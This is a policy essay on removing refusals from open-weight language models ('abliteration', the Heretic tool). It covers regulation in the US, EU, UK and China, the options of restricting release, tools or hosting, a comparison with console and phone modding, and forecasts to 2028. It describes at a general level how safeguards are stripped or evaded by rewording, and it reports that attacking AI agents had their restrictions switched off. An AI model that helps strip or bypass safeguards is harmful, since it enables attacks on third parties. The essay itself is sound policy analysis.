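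If these reports are accurate, the framework covers models that companies can still fix after release but not those they can't. It may omit open-weight models because no American one was close to the best closed models at hacking. The administration also wants more American open-weight models to compete with Chinese ones, and a review could discourage developers from releasing them. According to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), no federal policy requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models.

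In September, technology executives and President Trump signed a promise, which Trump reportedly called "morally binding", that AI companies would police themselves (Wright, 2026, *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China*). The promise seems unlikely to affect the hobbyists who publish altered models.

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent their models, including versions altered by other people, from causing a disaster. Responsibility would have passed to the person altering the model only after very expensive retraining. Critics said the bill would make releasing weights too risky, but Newsom gave other reasons for his veto.

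Removing a model's refusals probably doesn't violate section 1201 of US copyright law, because openly published weights have no digital lock to break. An encrypted model on a phone might be different. In 2024 the Copyright Office rejected an exemption for researchers who wanted to test AI systems, mainly hosted ones, for bias and other failings without legal risk. The Register of Copyrights found that the obstacles they described came mostly from companies' control over their own platforms, including the power to close accounts, which an exemption from section 1201 would not change. Researchers who download open weights avoid most of these obstacles.

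### Proposals in Washington, and China's position

Current American proposals focus more on Chinese models than on modified ones. In November 2026, officials were considering whether to require US companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). One example was Airbnb, whose customer service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen. It was unclear whether the idea had much support in the administration. As described, the requirement would make Airbnb disclose its use of an ordinary copy of Qwen but would not make anyone disclose that they had removed a model's refusals.

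Two House committee chairmen are investigating American companies' use of Chinese models, but US officials have not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies. A bill in Congress would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

The Manhattan Institute paper *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (Gupta, Fuller and Speer, 2026) calls for more American open-weight releases. It proposes letting AI companies cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law if they agree to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule. An independent evaluator would have to approve each model first. This could give developers better-tested models, but the evaluator would need to test them with their refusals removed.

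China opposes restrictions on its models. Its embassy in Washington told Reuters that politicising technology would "only stifle global AI advances and serve no one's interests". The government has promoted open-source AI. Its 2023 rules on generative AI make companies responsible for the content of services they offer to the public in China, which gives the government considerable control over Z.AI's service there. The rules don't cover a person abroad who runs a downloaded copy, and China has put few visible limits on the weights Z.AI releases abroad.

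The table shows which of the main measures apply to someone who removes a language model's refusals.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Does it cover refusal removal? |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties on model providers | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | Only above the computing threshold |
| EU ban on AI systems for abuse images | Agreed in May 2026, to apply from 2 December | Only for systems that make such images |
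| UK offence for abuse-image tools | Enacted in 2026 | Only if the tool is designed for that purpose |
| US Take It Down Act | In force | No, it covers images |
| US export controls | Available; used on two closed models in June 2026 | Generally not, once weights are public |
| White House testing framework | Voluntary, unpublished | No |
| US disclosure of Chinese AI use | Under discussion | No |
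| US open-model bill | Before Congress | No sign that it would |

### Should governments restrict release, tools or hosting?

Restricting release would have the largest effect, because every later measure has to deal with copies that nobody can recall. Fasano and colleagues think state and criminal hackers will probably use models like GLM-5.3 to cause real harm, but they grant that defenders benefit from the same abilities.

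Hugging Face's experience is the best argument on the other side. Closed models failed to help the company investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents, because the work meant submitting large amounts of real attack data. Boudier (2026) concludes in *Be Ready Before the Attack* that security teams should set up an open-weight model in advance. Boudier works for Hugging Face, which has an interest in open models, but the failure happened during a real attack. Closed-model companies could fix part of the problem by approving trusted defenders ahead of time, though a small organisation might not have been approved when it needed help.

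In July, Huang published an open letter defending open weights after reports that the administration might ban the use of Chinese open models. Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face endorsed it, while OpenAI and Anthropic did not. Wright observes that the dispute is partly commercial, since free models compete with closed-model companies' products. Huang argued that open weights also improve safeguards because more researchers can find dangerous flaws. That works well for ordinary software, whose developers can send out a fix, but with open weights the fix helps the next model, and people who want the flaw can keep using the old one.

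A national ban would also have uneven effects, because Airbnb would obey it but a criminal with a private copy would not, and foreign developers could keep publishing. The best case for restricting release is therefore limited to models that, with refusals removed, are clearly more capable than anything already public. Developers would hold back the weights of those models for months while defenders prepare. This would work only if developers in both the United States and China did it.

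Restricting refusal-removal tools seems less promising. The method is published mathematics, a competent programmer can recreate the software, and general steering tools that researchers use every day can produce much the same effect. Heretic's developer, Weidmann, told NPR in a report on WNYC's website that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, and people who dislike his tool may still agree. A ban would have to depend on a tool's purpose, as the British law does, but that would work less well here because refusal removal has so many lawful purposes.

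Restricting hosting is a more reasonable place to start. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that distributing altered models to everyone is different. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports that he also accepts that such models help security professionals investigate flaws. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the possible benefits don't justify the risk. Andrew Arditi, whose research led to abliteration, feels torn. He would like a middle ground between complete developer control and almost no limits, so that people could customise a model without removing every safeguard.

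Hosts could do more without deleting every altered model. Hugging Face could check the identity of anyone requesting the most capable ones, and more consistently remove those that publishers advertise for attacks. Novelists would still have thousands of smaller models, and security researchers would lose only a few minutes. The worked example suggests that many determined users would find a copy anyway, so these measures would mainly affect casual users. They still seem worth taking because they would inconvenience legitimate users so little.

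Paid services are easier to regulate than hobbyists. Abliteration is an American company with customers and a bank account, and it runs a model too large for most people to use at home. 商傳媒 reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations complained that US companies were selling dangerous abilities without any regulation. Requiring such companies to verify customers and watch for attacks would not affect private copies, but it would restore some of the safeguards that Z.AI lost when it published the weights.

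## What does the modding record predict for open-weight models?

If open-weight models follow the path of modded devices, hobbyists will keep altering each new release, a minority of local users will run the altered versions, and takedowns will barely slow anyone determined to find a copy. Most differences between models and devices make these outcomes more likely. The modding record is much less useful for predicting harm, because a pirated game costs its publisher a sale at most, while an altered model could help someone attack a hospital.

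### How a downloaded model differs from a locked device

| Feature | Locked device | Downloaded model | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware secret | Usually a key or check inside a chip | None; any computer with enough memory runs an altered file | Altered versions appear sooner and keep working |
| Patches and cut-offs | The maker can update the software or ban the device from its services | The developer can publish a better file but can't replace or disconnect old ones | Altered versions stay in use longer |
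| Cost to the user | Missed updates, bans, occasionally a ruined device | Disk space and perhaps some loss of ability; the original still works | More users try it |
| Expert work for each release | Usually a new flaw | Usually little, because the same software works on the next model | Shorter delays |
| Who bears the harm | Mostly companies that sell devices, games and apps | Often strangers, such as the victims of a hacker | The same amount of use can do more damage, so governments have more reason to act |
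| Reach of one copy | One tool can serve many owners, but each must modify a device | One altered file serves everyone who has the hardware or pays a host | A few skilled people can supply many users, and takedowns achieve less |

Five of the six differences favour modifiers. The most important is probably the difference in expert work, because expert work eventually ran short on the iPhone. Refusal removal doesn't depend on a flaw that the developer can fix. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* describes one Hugging Face account that used Heretic to alter models from 72 families in 79 days, nearly one family a day, which is far faster than any console hacker has worked.

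The lack of patches and cut-offs is also partly why people like local models. Vonk, who often recommends them, points out that nobody can take such a model away from its user, raise its price or quietly change it, and that this is equally true of GLM-5.3. AISI counts this permanence as both a benefit and a risk of open weights.

A single copy doesn't serve everyone, because not everyone can run it. According to a summary in 4o4-ai's *Claude Mythos and misguided open weight fearmongering*, Nathan Lambert thinks critics of open weights forget that a downloaded model is little use without the computing power and software to run it well. GLM-5.3, for example, needs more memory than most home computers have. The point applies much less to models with 3 to 8 billion weights, which run on an ordinary laptop and make up 41% of the altered files that 10a Labs found.

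Users also gain less from modifying a language model than they did from jailbreaking a phone, which lowers the forecast. The first iPhone ran no outside apps, so jailbreaking added almost everything it lacked. An unaltered language model already does most of what people ask of it. Someone who wants help with a spreadsheet has no reason to look for an altered version, however easy it is to install.

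Few people have compared open weights with earlier attempts to control copying. In *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, the security engineer Alec Muffett cites failed attempts to control the source code of the Unix operating system, cryptography, and copied music and films. He was arguing against efforts to prevent the theft of closed models, but his examples fit altered open models even better, because anyone can copy these things once they are released. He lists only failures, however, which weakens his argument. Microsoft kept the Xbox One secure for about 12 years, though it could hide its secrets in a chip, which the developer of a downloadable model can't do.

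Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) caution in the *Wisconsin Law Review* against the more familiar comparison of open AI models with open-source software. They argue that openness in AI is a matter of degree, because a developer can open some components of a system and keep others closed. Refusal removal illustrates their point. Programmers usually need a program's source code to change it much, but a user can remove an open-weight model's refusals even if the developer has kept the training data and training code closed.

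### Six forecasts to the end of 2028

The probabilities below are editorial judgements. No forecasting site seems to have an open question on these subjects, so there is no independent estimate to compare them with.

| Subject | What would make the forecast true by 31 December 2028 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Of the ten open-weight chat models released in 2028 with the most downloads that year, at least eight had an altered version on a public site within seven days of release | 85% |
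| Steering controls | The standard version of Ollama or LM Studio includes a control for steering a model's activations | 40% |
| Share of users | A survey of at least 1,000 people who run models locally, not recruited through groups devoted to altered models, finds that more than 10% used one in the previous month | 70%, if anyone publishes such a survey |
| Purpose | New Hugging Face repositories in 2028 for removing refusals outnumber those for every other use of steering combined | 90% |
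| Takedowns | Of the altered language models that Hugging Face removes in 2027 and 2028 after at least a month online, half or more are still on a public site 30 days later, as the original file or a repackaged copy (void if there are fewer than ten removals) | 80% |
| Laws | The United States (federally), the EU or the UK enacts a law against supplying tools that remove a language model's refusals, not counting laws limited to sexual images | 15% |

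#### Delay before altered versions appear

Device owners usually waited months for an easy tool. GLM-5.3 is a closer precedent for open-weight models, and people could download altered copies of it within days. One case is a weak base rate, but the hundreds of newly altered models that appeared each month in early 2026 also suggest a short wait. The wait is so much shorter than for devices because nobody has to find a new flaw. Young's results give little reason to expect that newer models will take much longer to alter.

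If the ten models were independent, 85% would imply that each had about an 86% chance of having an altered version within a week. A miss would most likely come from a model whose internal design is so unusual that existing software can't edit it without an update. The forecast covers the most downloaded models because these are usually small enough for hobbyists to edit at home. For the ten most capable models, 65% would be more reasonable. Altered versions of some of those may be available only as paid services, which wouldn't count. Abliteration, for example, sells access to its altered GLM-5.3 but does not let customers download it, according to Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026).

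#### Steering controls in mainstream software

Apple added copy and paste two years after the iPhone's launch, and a warmer night-time screen colour nine years after it. Most of the other features it took from jailbreakers came between those dates. If steering controls follow the same pattern, they have a fair chance, but no better, of being adopted within two more years.

Ollama and LM Studio, a desktop program for running local models, have less reason to hesitate than Apple had, because a steering control would not threaten their business and AI coding tools have made small features easy to build. But llama.cpp, a free program on which much local software depends, has supported steering vectors since 2024, and most people who run models locally still don't seem to use them, which suggests weak demand rather than a technical obstacle. A prompt works better for most of what users want, and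 users would complain about a slider that made a model worse at arithmetic without warning. The estimate is as high as 40% mainly because the developer of DwarfStar 4 thought steering worth including from the start.

#### Share of local users who run altered models

Jailbreaking peaked at just under 10% of iPhones in Flurry's data, and nearly half of those phones' owners gave it up whenever Apple released an update. People who run models locally never have to choose between updating and keeping a modification, because they can keep an altered model beside the original and switch between them, much as Nintendo DS owners could take out a flash cartridge. It therefore makes sense to start from Flurry's peak instead of an average and adjust it slightly upward, because people who run models at home have already shown that they care about privacy or control.

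A central estimate of about 15% seems reasonable for the share of local users who run altered models in a given month, with a 5% chance that the share exceeds half. The estimate is not much higher mainly because ordinary models already meet most needs.

Download figures can't narrow this range much. Enterprise DNA's *An "uncensored" 27B open-weight model claiming near-frontier reasoning* reports that one altered model, based on Alibaba's Qwen, had 552,026 downloads. The article is promotional, and software probably made many of the downloads, so the number of users could be far smaller. Still, such a model very likely interests more than the thousand or so people who publish altered models themselves.

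#### Refusal removal against other uses of steering

Refusal removal will almost certainly be the most common change in the public files. By early 2026, people were publishing over 300 newly altered models a month. Nobody has counted the shared steering vectors for tone or style, but there seem to be far fewer of them. The chance of a reversal is about 10%, mostly because a popular program could let users easily publish their own slider settings.

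People may use steering tools on their own computers quite differently from what the public record shows. About 38% of jailbroken iPhones had run a pirated app, so even the use that worried developers most was probably a minority one. The share could be higher for refusal removal with steering tools, because prompting handles tone and length so well that the remaining users might mostly want to get past refusals. But someone who wants that can download an altered model instead, which leaves the tools to researchers and people who enjoy adjusting things. The second effect seems slightly stronger, so refusal removal could dominate the public record and still be a minority use of steering tools.

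#### What takedowns achieve

Takedowns have a poor record so far. GitHub removed more than 8,500 copies of Yuzu, yet people could still get successors a year later. Stokel-Walker found that Hugging Face removed one altered GLM-5.3 but left up another from the same publisher. Civitai's deletions are the best evidence that takedowns can work, since only about one in ten of the deleted image models turned up on Hugging Face. But that count covered only Hugging Face, and the language models in this forecast would usually have repackaged copies before a takedown.

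The forecast covers only models that were online for at least a month, because if Hugging Face removed a model within an hour of its upload, there might be no copies to find. The probability of finding a copy would also be lower for very large models, which cost more to store. Even a successful takedown may make little difference to users, because another publisher has often released an altered version of the same original model.

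#### Laws against the tools

The precedents conflict. In 1998 the United States banned the supply of tools for breaking copyright locks, and in 2026 Britain banned AI tools designed to generate child sexual abuse images. But no large jurisdiction seems to have banned tools that remove a language model's refusals, and those tools have many lawful uses.

Most of the political pressure on open-weight models concerns measures that would not affect Heretic, and so does the government's response. Lawfare relays a claim that every three to five months, leading AI companies or their allies ask the Trump administration to ban open-weight models. Its only source is an unnamed person whom Axios described as close to the administration. If it is true, the lobbying has failed repeatedly. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, as of October, the government had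 not put Chinese open-weight developers on its trade blacklist over claims that they had copied American models. Zhou describes a narrower response that includes bans on government purchases and support for American competitors.

American free-speech law is another obstacle. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights serve mainly as instructions for machines, whereas people use source code to express ideas to each other. Heretic is source code, so by that reasoning a ban on it would face stronger objections than a ban on the models it produces. The objections might still fail. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that DeCSS, a program for decrypting DVDs, was speech, but upheld an order under section 1201 that stopped a magazine from posting it online.

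AI is developing so quickly that a lot could change in two years. A serious attack that investigators traced to an altered model could change the politics within weeks, and that possibility accounts for most of the 15%. A binding American restriction on publishing the weights of the most capable models seems about twice as likely, because it would apply to a few companies instead of thousands of hobbyists.

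### What would the device makers' measures look like for AI?

#### Official access for legitimate users

Microsoft's developer mode gave Xbox owners an approved way to run their own software. The nearest AI counterpart is a less restricted version of a hosted model, offered to people the developer has vetted. Anthropic released one in June 2026, when it put out the same model in two forms. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Fable 5 passes questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, while the new version of Mythos lacks some of those safeguards.

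Such a programme has to work in an emergency. According to Boudier, closed models failed to help Hugging Face analyse the July 2026 break-in, which involved tens of thousands of automated actions. The programme would need to approve defenders in advance, including those at small organisations, and let them submit real attack data in bulk. Developers should test it with the logs of a real break-in before anyone has to rely on it.

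The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* draws a harsher lesson from the same incident. Someone at the company running the attacking agents had switched off their restrictions, while the defender's tools still had theirs. The firm concludes that a vendor's safeguards "constrain the compliant and inconvenience nobody else". That overstates the case, since AI companies do catch some criminals on their own services. The incident is a good reason to give defenders better access, but a weaker one to drop safeguards altogether.

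Official access also can't satisfy everyone who prefers a local model. Lawfare points out that OpenAI lets customers fine-tune its models without receiving the weights, but restricts what they can train on and requires them to upload their data to its servers. A therapist might reasonably refuse to upload confidential notes. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues for considering options between fully open and fully closed models. One such option would be to give the weights only to vetted laboratories. They could then work privately, but a single leak would make the model public.

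Developer mode probably helped protect the Xbox One by satisfying some of the few people able to break it, but removing a model's refusals no longer takes rare skill. Better official access would therefore be worthwhile because it would give novelists, doctors and security staff less reason to use altered models, but it would hardly slow down anyone else. Training models to refuse fewer harmless requests, the closest equivalent to Apple copying popular jailbreak features, would have the same effect.

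#### Checks at services the model must reach

A console maker can ban a modified machine from online play. A local model can write a fraudulent email offline, but the fraudster still has to send it, reach a victim and collect the money. The nearest counterparts to a console ban are therefore checks by email providers, phone companies and banks. Similarly, many companies that make DNA to order already screen requests for dangerous sequences, whether a person or a model designed them.

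Remote attestation would not transfer well to open-weight models. A website could require proof that a visitor's computer was running only approved AI software, but the visitor could run an altered model on a second computer and copy the text across. Checks on the action avoid this problem because they don't depend on identifying the model. However, many competing companies would have to bear the cost of these checks, and wrongly blocked customers would need a way to appeal. The checks also can't prevent harm that requires no outside service, such as generating abuse images for private use or encouraging a lonely person to plan violence.

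Some open-weight developers may also depend on a closed service before release, because they can train their models on a closed model's answers, a practice called distillation. Zhou reports that in October 2026 Anthropic accused unnamed parties of distilling Claude on an industrial scale, and restricted users' ability to edit conversation history. Blocking distillation could delay the next capable open model and its altered versions, but only if distillation explains much of open models' progress. According to Lawfare, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and so has little reason to flatter a competitor, wrote that distillation could not explain away the performance of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

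#### Pressure on concentrated suppliers

Nintendo's action against Team Xecuter hurt the group's customers because they relied on it for updates. Three accounts posted about half of the repackaged copies on Hugging Face, which makes them obvious targets for similar action, but their users don't rely on them for updates.

Paid services are better targets for enforcement. Abliteration keeps its altered GLM-5.3 on its own servers, so closing the service or requiring it to check customers would affect everyone who uses that version. They would then have to find another host or rent the hardware themselves, and companies that rent out large numbers of AI chips could be asked to check customers too.

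Someone would need the legal power to do this, and the developer's licence could provide it. Z.AI already requires very large companies to pass a review before selling access to GLM-5.3, and it alone decides what the review involves, according to Noze. For its next model, Z.AI could lower the $10 billion revenue threshold and refuse permission to services that remove safeguards. It would then have to sue services that ignored the licence, and would lose some customers who worry about being refused. Governments could instead license the hosts directly, which fits Khawam's advice to look for points where somebody still has control.

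#### Hardware locks

The Xbox One's chip ran only software that Microsoft had approved. An AI chip could similarly block unapproved weights, or report what it was running to somebody else. Researchers have proposed versions of this, mostly for large data centres.

On home computers, a chip lock that allowed only approved models to run would be weak and intrusive. Nearly every maker of suitable chips would have to take part, including those in China, and some authority would have to approve each model. Millions of existing processors would remain unlocked. Ordinary compression would also cause trouble because it changes most of the numbers in a model's file. A chip that accepted only exact copies of an approved model would reject a harmless compressed version, while one that accepted near matches might let through an abliterated model, because abliteration changes the weights only a little.

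Such chips might be practical in data centres, for the few models too large to run anywhere else, because there are fewer owners to persuade and inspectors could visit. But the first design would probably contain mistakes, and a chip with a mistake like the one in the Switch's startup code would stay in use for years.

### How the comparison could mislead

#### It may make altered models look too safe

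Altered models improve with each release because the people who edit them start from a stronger original, whereas a modchip did not improve after installation. Altered models may also take less skill to use. Many modders who could break a console's lock had nothing useful to do with the console until someone wrote software for it, but a capable AI agent can write the software itself. In Anthropic's browser test, GLM-5.3 needed only a little of an expert's attention. If later models need none, the shortage of skilled criminals that has limited AI hacking so far will matter much less.

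Saxe expects criminals to build a hidden market around open-weight models, selling access to private copies as they already sell malware and stolen passwords. Customers wouldn't need an expensive computer or any knowledge of how to run a model. Modchip sellers had to find gamers willing to take a soldering iron to a console, whereas these sellers would be supplying an existing criminal market. Public evidence doesn't yet show a market of this size, but it would be hard to see from outside.

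#### It may make them look too dangerous

Device makers' locks blocked all unapproved software until somebody broke them. A model's refusals are a much weaker barrier, since users can often get around them by rewording a request, so removing them changes less than breaking a device lock did. *Guardrails Under Test* describes a Tech Against Terrorism pilot that compared how open and closed models respond to terrorist misuse. The altered models had almost no guardrails left, but the results were poor even with those models excluded.

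According to 4o4-ai, Lambert thinks critics treat the gap between open and closed models as fixed, when it keeps changing. An altered copy of today's best open model may be alarming now but unremarkable in two years, when defenders have better tools. This is reassuring only if defenders use those tools, and many hospitals and town councils run software that is years out of date.

The device cases are also a biased sample. People wrote histories of the iPhone, the Wii and the PlayStation 3 because large groups modified them. Hardly anyone has written about the many locked printers and televisions their owners left alone, so modding rates from famous devices will be too high for an average device. This would have been a serious objection in 2023, but it matters less now that people have altered thousands of open-weight models, which clearly belong with the popular devices.

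These objections conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns the worst users and the other the average effect. Perhaps 15% of local users will run altered models, mostly for harmless uses such as fiction, and one criminal group with a private copy will still do more damage than all the rest. The harm from iPhone app piracy and diesel tampering was more spread out. The piracy losses came from thousands of small purchases that people didn't make, and the pollution came from hundreds of thousands of trucks. Modified drones are a better match, because a single reckless flight can matter more than all the harmless ones.
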